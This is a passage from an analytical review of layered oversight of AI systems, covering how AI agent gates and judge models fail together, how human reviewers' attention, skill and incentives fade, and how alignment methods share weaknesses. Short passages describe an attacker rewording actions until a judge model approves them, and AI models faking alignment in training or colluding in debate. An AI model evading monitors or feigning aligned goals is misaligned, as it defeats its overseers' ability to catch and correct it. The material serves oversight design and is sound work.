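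A gate can be different and still be too weak to add much. Yang tried a 50-pattern blocklist that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. It added nine catches, more than the cloud pack but far fewer than the full rule layer, which added 86.

### How far the agent-gate result extends

When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, the broad pattern of which gates failed together stayed the same. Pairs of judges still scored 1.20–1.37 on the stricter count, and the rule layer with one judge scored 1.88–2.18. But one tier missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95, mostly because it was a different version of the model.

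Other features of the study favour the rule layer. Yang also built the software that contains the rules, and the same project supplied all three sets of actions. One set was used to tune the rules, and the project team added rules after seeing failures in another. The third set covered cloud services and other areas that the default rules do not target, and the rule layer missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions (52.9%).

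Yang also tested the gates on 558 risky command-line snippets collected by another research team, and every gate missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means two gates' misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent, the rule layer paired with a judge scored 0.43–0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11–0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but for both kinds of pair, multiplying the miss rates would have badly underestimated how often both gates missed the same snippet.

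Even on the main data, the near-perfect match between the joint miss rate and the product of the separate miss rates is based on seven joint misses. Yang set a formal test for independence in advance, and no pair passed it. The study detected no link between the rule layer's misses and the judges', but it did not show that they are independent.

The study also did not include an adaptive adversary, meaning an attacker who learns how the gates work and changes tactics. Such an attacker can write an action that matches none of the patterns and then reword it until the judge allows it. The rate at which ordinary dangerous actions get past both gates is a poor guide to how long this would take.

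Yang also could not establish why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any gate to recognise, or language models may share a weakness. Yang could attribute between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted reviews. The cause affects the remedy, because a different kind of gate can cover a weakness specific to language models but may do no better on an action disguised well enough to fool any gate.

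### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

If models come to share more of their mistakes as they improve, a model used as a fallback for another will become less useful even if both are more accurate. The two main studies disagree on whether this sharing increases.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree because they are usually right. Two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them. Goel and colleagues therefore measured agreement beyond what chance would produce, and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models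 made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity than easier ones, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend.

Similarity also distorted how models graded one another. Alibaba's large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, models whose answers resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. A fallback with this bias would be most lenient towards a primary that makes the same errors it does.

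*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) effectively repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among three or five solutions achieved less than half of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and about a quarter when all the solutions came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of what Goel and colleagues found.

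Nogueira and colleagues suggest that stronger models avoid simple errors that weaker ones share. In one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 solutions that failed because they ran too slowly, and the strongest models did not make that mistake. Multiple-choice questions may hide this effect, because they offer only a few ways to be wrong. The studies also cover different models. Goel and colleagues used models from early 2025 or before, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest systems. The trend among the strongest current models is therefore uncertain, though both studies found that errors overlap far more than they would if models failed independently.

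Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures were more alike on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The average similarity score was 3.39 on these tests, compared with 2.04 on ordinary ones. Most or all of that difference may come from how they calculated the score. Two programs with identical failures score higher when there are more tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

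### Separate companies with a common source

Organisations usually try to make checks independent by having someone else do them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains that IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model, or different models trained on much of the same public code. Their separation would then be little evidence that they miss different flaws.

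Ghanem proposes measuring independence by comparing how often a checker misses the primary system's flaws with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If it misses 30% of the primary's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the checker shares some of the primary's blind spots. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The ratio is specific to each pairing of primary and checker, so a checker that works well with one model may work badly with another. Human reviewers also lose their independence from the model if they read its verdict before forming an opinion.

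The methods that developers use to make AI systems safe in the first place may also fail together. Dung and Mai examined seven of these alignment techniques and judged which of seven unfavourable conditions could defeat each one. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the last two shared a sixth. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend that it shared its developers' goals. A developer who used all three might therefore have little more protection than one of them would provide.

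Dung and Mai found a more promising combination in debate and representation engineering, which work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive system, but it fails if the two collude. Representation engineering identifies and alters patterns in a model's internal activity. It involves no second system that could collude, but a deceptive model might defeat it. Both techniques could still fail if a model behaved well in training and dangerously in new situations.

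This analysis consists of judgements, not measurements, and it shows only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely that is. It is also inconsistent in places. The summary table lists a technique called iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The close similarity of the three cheap techniques is more convincing, because they all rely on the same training process and on someone being able to recognise good answers.

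### A different mechanism or a better copy

The break-even rule can be used to value a fallback that works differently from the primary. The harm a fallback prevents is proportional to 1 − q, the share of the primary's failures that it catches. Behind one of Yang's judges, a second judge catches 51% of the remaining failures and the rule layer catches 88%. An operator could therefore spend about 1.7 times as much on the rule layer as on the second judge, including the cost of false alarms, even though the rule layer is slightly less accurate alone.

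A second layer similar to the first can still be worth having if it takes few resources to run. Yang's second judge cut the joint miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%. This eliminated about half of the misses, though the reduction was far smaller than multiplying the judges' miss rates would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by the software researcher Les Hatton, who argued that several versions of a program can be useful even if their failures are not independent.

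How an operator combines the layers also matters. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the best pairing of two models reached a reliability of 0.97 under majority voting, while the stronger of the two reached 0.98 alone. In a vote, weaker solutions can outvote a correct one. A gate that can only block actions cannot undo another gate's block, but it can add false alarms, since any one gate can stop a harmless action.

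A gate on an AI agent may be cheaper to run if it uses a different mechanism, because matching text against patterns takes very little computing. Yang makes this point but did not measure the costs. The larger expense is probably upkeep, since people must write new patterns whenever the agent starts a new kind of work. Cost is the usual objection to diverse layers, and it was a real problem for N-version programming, which required a separate team for each version. Nogueira and colleagues note that N-version programming remained confined to a few fields where failure has severe consequences.

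A layer of a different kind may also be too weak to be worth adding. If two judges' misses overlap as much as Yang measured, a second judge adds more protection than an independent layer that misses over 49% of dangerous actions. The rule layer missed 53% of the dangerous actions in the set it was not designed for. On that set, combinations that included the rules beat pairs of judges in only 1 of 12 comparisons under the stricter count. When reviews counted as catches, they won none and tied six.

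## How human attention and skill fade when failures are rare

Operators often choose a person as the fallback for an automated system, partly because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. A person on standby can fail in three ways. They may not notice that anything is wrong (a loss of vigilance). They may notice, but not know what the system was doing or what state it has left things in (a loss of situation awareness). Or they may understand the problem but have lost the skill to fix it. An alarm will get the attention of a pilot whose mind has wandered, but she may still not know where the aircraft is, or may have forgotten how to land it.

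### Bainbridge's argument

The idea that automation itself causes these losses goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants whose operators had once controlled everything by hand. Her argument has six steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. This leaves the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails.
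2. People cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.
3. Someone who takes over must know what the process is currently doing, and that knowledge takes time to build up.
4. Taking over also requires manual skill and an understanding of the process, and both fade without use.
5. The operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which makes the job harder than normal control.
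6. So the more reliable the automation, the less ready the operator is to replace it, and the more training the operator may need.

Experiments could refute the claims about attention, the time needed to build a picture of the process, and fading skill. The rest is mostly reasoning from those claims and from how designers divide the work.

Bainbridge's evidence for the empirical claims is uneven. For attention, she cites laboratory experiments from 1950. For the time operators need to understand the state of a plant, she observes that those who control it by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it is doing. For skill, she cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth. These studies show that skill improves control, but they don't show how quickly it fades.

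Operators would have some difficulty supervising automation even if their attention and skill never faded. A plant installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and consider more factors. The operator therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### Missing what seldom appears

The experiments that Bainbridge cites were classic vigilance tests. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people in such tests look for brief signals, whereas a radiologist can look at an image for as long as she wants. A safety driver in an automated car has the first kind of task, and someone who approves an AI agent's actions one by one has the second. People with no time limit might be expected to miss very little.

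People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In a thousand images, that means 35 misses out of 500 targets at 50%, and 3 out of 10 at 1%. The conditional miss rate, q, more than quadrupled, but the number of misses fell more than tenfold, so the higher miss rate cancelled only part of the benefit of having fewer targets.

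Much of the effect comes from a change in how readily people report a target. *How one block of trials influences the next* explains that when targets are rare, people usually miss more of them, raise fewer false alarms and give up searching sooner. This habit is reasonable when misses and false alarms are about equally harmful, but not when a miss could kill someone. Wandering attention also contributes. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing 60 volunteers' searches when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials.

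Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe showed specialists the same breast cancer images in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when the images came in a set with many cancers. The cancers were the same, so harder cases cannot explain the difference. The result also means that a test with many faults will make a reviewer look better than she is in daily work, so the colleague who slips old errors into the hospital pharmacist's trays has to plant them sparingly.

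How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people notice it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who catches an AI agent's formatting mistakes every day may therefore still miss the one time it deletes a backup.

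People overseeing AI agents may check less carefully after even one correct task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some tasks failed visibly and others contained a silent defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident in the work, and seeing the outcome did not make them less confident in later rounds.

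### Remedies for lapses of attention

Researchers have tested more remedies for missed targets than for the other two losses, and most have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one helped. They inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people after each trial whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* explains that the bursts led people to expect more targets, so they became readier to report one. Under the break-even rule, having fewer misses is worth the extra false alarms if a miss does enough more harm than a false alarm.

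False feedback works in a similar way. Experimenters told people they had missed targets when there were none, and those people then found more of the real targets. An employer that did this for long would probably lose its reviewers' trust. Bainbridge worried that making a computer fail on purpose to keep its operator alert would also damage trust.

Some misses are hasty answers. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who could go back and correct a response caught many of their own misses. This helps only when the person saw the target but answered too fast, not when they stopped looking. But it would be easy to add a few seconds to an approval screen for the reviewer to take back a "yes".

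Rotating staff every half hour would keep them within the limit Bainbridge cites. This addresses tiredness and boredom over a shift, but a fresh reviewer would probably still adapt to how rarely targets appear. Adding a second reader is an alternative, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets among the images did not improve detection compared with having two people screen them.

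Another common suggestion is to give the watcher something to do, but the task has to require thought. Bainbridge notes that plants often made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that detecting a rare event quickly requires an automatic alarm, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm stops working.

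### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Studying airline pilots is one way to separate the three losses, because they keep working while automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use and, roughly every two minutes, asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

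The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director is a display that shows which control movements to make). Yet the pilots left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities when they flew an arrival this way. They did worst when breaking off a landing. According to the paper's table of results, they strayed from the assigned speed while doing so on 2 of 32 occasions with the flight director on and 12 of 32 with it off. One sentence in the text reverses this comparison, but the table's figures are what one would expect if the skill had faded somewhat. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-flying as rusty but largely intact.

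The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. They had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill all 16 had learned in training but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use it. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they should have broken off the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner and colleagues attribute the worst errors to a failure to keep checking the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what came next.

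In another part of the test, Casner and colleagues gave the pilots faulty instruments and switched off the automatic warnings. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made all the airspeed readings false, 15 followed them until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times. At least in a simulator, where they knew someone was testing them, the pilots stayed vigilant and made their mistakes after they had noticed the problem.

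The study tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so it can show which skills were weak but not that automation had weakened them. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that provides some of the missing evidence. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, stopped all their flying for four months and then tested them again. The trainees had largely kept their ability to control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

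Physical skills that people once learned thoroughly therefore seem to fade less than Bainbridge suggested. Her claim about knowledge has held up better. She also warned that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run plants by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already has, from "never-skilling", in which the person never acquires it. Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand, and caution that their results may not apply if training changes.

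### Keeping track of what the system is doing

The pilots' navigation errors were largely failures of situation awareness, and mind wandering may have contributed. Pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% without either. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). These correlations, from 16 pilots, don't establish that mind wandering caused the errors, because less able pilots may also be more prone to it.

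The clearest test here of replacing monitoring with an active task had pilots fly by hand. This kept their minds on the flight, but they made no fewer course, speed or altitude errors than with the autopilot. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots should follow the automation more actively, but question whether people can get better at this when the system seldom fails.

Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. People who were given a long record of the agent's steps overlooked small errors with large consequences. With a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The added confidence could do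 harm if it leads them to check less.

Bainbridge recommends giving the operator time. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the system should do so automatically, and a person can then work out what happened. If the process has to keep running, as an aircraft in flight does, practiced emergency responses may give the operator a few minutes. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and Bainbridge argues that no one should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

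### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

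Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

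But the clinics changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors spent less time on each, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

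Detection with the AI on was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% before the AI arrived, which is another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided group have got worse. A change in patients or workload would also lower detection both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

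A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI alerting aid, while they used it and after its removal, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. After its removal, their rate did not differ from the starting level once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

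The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish drop may have come from a temporary habit of relying on the AI's markings. Such a lapse of attention seems more plausible than doctors with an average of 27 years' experience losing the ability to recognise adenomas within three months.

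A Japanese study makes that explanation less certain. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors alternated between working with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 matched examinations, unaided detection did not decline. If alternating had caused the drop in Poland, we would expect a drop in Japan too. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, which could hide a small loss.

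*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, the Polish one. The evidence that AI deskills experienced endoscopists is therefore weak, but nobody has ruled out the effect.

### Skill loss after using AI assistants

Experiments outside medicine can randomly assign people to use AI, which removes many of these confounders. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 1,222 participants AI help with arithmetic or reading for 10 to 15 minutes and then took it away. Those participants then did worse and gave up more often than participants who had never had the help.

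Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse after it was gone, and their scores with the AI overstated their ability without it. An employer that judges reviewers by their results with AI could likewise overestimate their skill. But Wu and colleagues did not randomly assign people to ask for help, so those who asked may already have been struggling.

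These experiments do not measure how an expert's skill slowly fades on standby. People don't forget arithmetic in fifteen minutes, so the drop may reflect lost motivation or a jarring change of routine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that such results do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss, and cites another experiment that detected no loss.

### When a lost skill no longer matters

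Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who trust the AI to spot growths can focus on other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths are dangerous. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

Whether patients gain overall depends on how often the AI is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points from AI across 20 randomised trials. If unaided detection falls by 6 points, as it did in Poland, total detection still rises when doctors have the AI for more than about 43% of examinations. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies that also found a benefit for doctors of every skill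 level. In the Polish clinics, however, detection with the AI was lower than detection before it arrived, so on those figures even using the AI for every examination would not produce an overall gain.

Higher detection may not always mean better care, either. In the Japanese study, which had groups of equal size, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the AI and 16 with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier cause, since the cancers averaged about 2 cm across.

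The 43% figure also rests on the assumption that doctors need their unaided skill only when the AI is off. If the AI is running but misses a growth, the doctor is the fallback, and a doctor who looks only where the AI has placed markings will miss it too. People can safely lose a skill only if they don't need it during outages or to catch the primary system's mistakes.

### What practice has achieved

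To keep skills from fading, Bainbridge proposes that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. She adds that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies.

Casner and colleagues' results support her on that point. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings. These seven did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar faults. They recommend more practice in navigation and diagnosis, and cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain these skills, though they did not test this themselves.

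Van de Sande and colleagues propose that endoscopists have scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off. The Polish doctors were already doing something similar, performing 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If their ability did decline, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and showed no decline. Finding out whether unaided work protects skill would require a trial that compares different amounts of it.

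Changing how the AI gives help may preserve skills better than switching it off now and then. Wu and colleagues found that people who did more of the reasoning themselves while the AI was available improved more, though motivated people may be likelier both to reason for themselves and to improve. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* summarises stronger evidence from an experiment in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice than students without AI, but worse afterwards. An AI tutor that guided students through the work largely removed this harm. However, these students were still learning the material, and experts whose skills are fading from disuse may respond differently.

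## How pay, budgets and shared responsibility weaken a fallback

A reviewer with the attention and skill to catch a failure may still not try very hard. Checking takes effort, and an employer usually sees only the result. If the AI is nearly always right, the results will be too, whether or not anyone checked them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the more reliable the AI is, the more an employer must pay to keep people checking it, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon explains that workers put in less effort because they realise a careful review is unlikely to find anything.

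Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives the paradox from a simple model. An AI gets a task wrong with probability p. In the paper's main example, a reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is her chance of catching an error if there is one, so her conditional miss rate, q, is 1 − e. Effort costs her e²/2 in the same units as her pay, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

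Suppose the employer pays R for each correct result. A result is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so her expected gain per task is

R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2

Extra effort raises her expected pay at the rate R × p and her costs at the rate e, so she chooses e = R × p. To get e = 0.5, the employer must set R = 5 when p is 0.1 and R = 500 when p is 0.001. The effort costs her only 0.125 in either case. Almost all the money is for results that the AI would have got right without her.

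Few tasks involve enough potential harm to justify such pay. Review at e = 0.5 prevents 0.5 × p × H of harm per task, where H is the harm from an uncaught failure, and costs about 0.5 ÷ p. The review is therefore worth paying for only if H exceeds roughly 1 ÷ p². When p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, this threshold rises from about 100 to about a million. If the employer could observe effort and pay 0.125 for it directly, the threshold would rise only from 2.5 to 250.

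Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways an employer might respond: delay adopting the better AI, rely on it without review, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last option can make sense in this model. Suppose an uncaught failure costs 1 million. If the AI fails on 1 task in 10, the employer can pay the reviewer 10 per correct result, and the reviewer will catch every error. If the AI fails on 1 task in 1,000, the total cost is about 1,000 per task with or without a reviewer. An AI used alone must fail on only 1 task in 100,000 to cost as little as the AI that fails on 1 in 10 with a reviewer.

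Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this example. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks don't avoid this, because paying for correct answers in a random sample is still a linear scheme. A second theorem covers any scheme that bases pay on accuracy, as long as an extra correct result never lowers pay. The required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, though for reviewers who are indifferent to risk, the theorem guarantees only logarithmic growth.

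The proof of the second theorem assumes that one fixed pay rule must sustain the effort at every value of p, so the theorem doesn't apply to an employer who can change the rule as the AI improves. Suppose p is 0.001 and the reviewer's only pay is a bonus of 824 for each error-free batch of 1,000 tasks. The reviewer again chooses e = 0.5 and earns the bonus on about 61% of batches, so the expected cost is about 0.50 per task instead of 500.

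But the batches must get longer as failures get rarer. If the AI fails once in a million tasks, a batch needs about a million tasks to keep the cost that low. A reviewer who handles 100 tasks a day would need 10,000 working days, or about forty years, to finish one. The employer must also find out whether every result was correct, which may cost more than the review itself.

Both theorems also assume that pay cannot be negative. If the employer could fine the reviewer 500 for each error she let through, she would choose e = 0.5 at p = 0.001 and expect to lose 0.25 per task in fines. A wage of 0.375 would cover the fines and her effort. But a single fine would equal her wages from more than 1,300 tasks, which few workers could afford. The threat of dismissal can serve as a fine if the job is valuable enough to the worker.

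In this model, effort declines smoothly because the first bit of care is almost no burden. If even a glance is a real burden, checking can stop altogether. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the paper's illustration, a worker who spends 2.5 units of effort redoing a task stops checking once the AI fails on fewer than 1 task in 16, if her error-spotting skill is 1 on the paper's scale. If her skill is 0.5, she stops at 1 in 8. As the AI improves, the workers who are worst at finding errors therefore stop checking first.

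### Making the checking easier or narrower

An employer can reduce the pay it must offer by making review easier. A better screen that halves the cost of any given effort also halves R. But if p falls a hundredfold, the cost of effort must also fall a hundredfold to keep R the same.

Telling people where to look may help more. Knowledge at Wharton reports that organisations benefit from an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the AI's error rate p is 0.001 overall, but all the errors occur in a recognisable 1% of tasks, where it fails one time in ten. The employer can pay a reviewer 5 for each correct result on those tasks and leave the rest unreviewed. The expected cost is then less than 0.05 per task, averaged over all tasks. Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a valuable skill in its own right. However, this saving depends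 on the AI not failing in the other 99% of tasks, which nobody reviews any more.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy. With probability r, the system secretly gives the reviewer a wrong answer in place of the AI's own. They call this a sentinel task. If she corrects it, she earns a bonus b. Her expected gain from effort is now

r × b × e − e²/2

which is highest at e = r × b. The AI's failure rate no longer matters. With r = 0.05 and b = 10, she chooses e = 0.5, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task. At p = 0.001, that is about a two-thousandth of what accuracy-based pay would cost. The employer could also plant a tenth as many errors and pay ten times the bonus, for the same effort at the same expected cost.

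This works only if the reviewer knows the rules. If she believes only 1% of tasks are sentinels when 5% are, she will choose e = 0.1. An employer can reduce this problem by publishing the rate and showing reviewers which planted errors they missed.

She must also be unable to tell sentinels from ordinary tasks. Suppose she recognises 80% of them. She will take full care over those, because catching each one earns a guaranteed bonus of 10. Only about 1% of the remaining tasks are now sentinels, so her effort on those tasks drops to roughly 0.1. If the employer also used sentinels to measure her performance, it would record a catch rate of 82%, even though she caught only about 10% of the AI's real errors.

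The employer also needs to withdraw planted errors that the reviewer misses. This is easy in data labelling, the use that Yin and colleagues study, because the employer can discard the sentinel answers, but it is harder with prescriptions or payments. With r = 0.05 and e = 0.5, the reviewer misses a planted error on 2.5% of all tasks. If p is 0.001, she catches a real error on only about 0.05% of them. If a planted error does as much harm as a real one, the scheme does more harm than the review prevents once withdrawal fails more than about 2% of the time. At p = one in a million, that threshold falls to about one failure in 50,000. Sentinels therefore suit decisions that wait in a queue before taking effect much better than split-second decisions such as a driver's.

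No one has yet shown that people respond to the scheme as the model predicts. Yin and colleagues tested it on real survey and protein data, but they simulated the reviewers using the model's own formula for effort. The model also assumes that all reviewers are alike and that the employer knows how accuracy depends on effort.

### Who pays for skill that clients cannot see

The employer also needs a reason to pay for good review, and its customers may not provide one. Bauer (2026) points out in *The Institutional Window* that when AI makes all professional work look good, a client cannot tell from a radiology report whether the radiologist could still catch the AI's mistakes. A firm that lets this skill fade will not lose customers over it until a failure occurs.

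Firms could prove their skill by accepting liability for errors. A firm that catches more of the AI's mistakes expects to pay out less, so it can afford to promise more. This is like fining the reviewer, except that a firm is more likely to be able to pay. But Bauer shows that the law often makes this harder. Common-law courts may strike down agreed damages that are far out of proportion to the client's interest, and in some legal systems the state or a shared insurance pool pays instead of the firm.

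Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also argues that better AI makes skill more expensive to maintain. In his model, staff learn only from AI failures on cases they work through themselves. In radiology, where he assumes the AI fails 10% of the time, they must work through 92% of cases to keep their skill constant. If the AI failed 1% of the time and nothing else changed, they would have to work through about 99%, which would wipe out most of the expected labour savings. That seems too pessimistic, since people can also learn from simulators and old cases. But that training also costs money, and the firm must pay for it at a time when its record makes the training seem unnecessary.

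### How organisations drift towards accidents

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed the best-known account of what happens to safeguards under this kind of pressure. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes an organisation moving within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and it has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of working to avoid exhaustion. Both push the organisation towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest to see. *Designing System Reforms* calls this process "migration" and explains that it causes accidents when changes in working practices erode existing controls.

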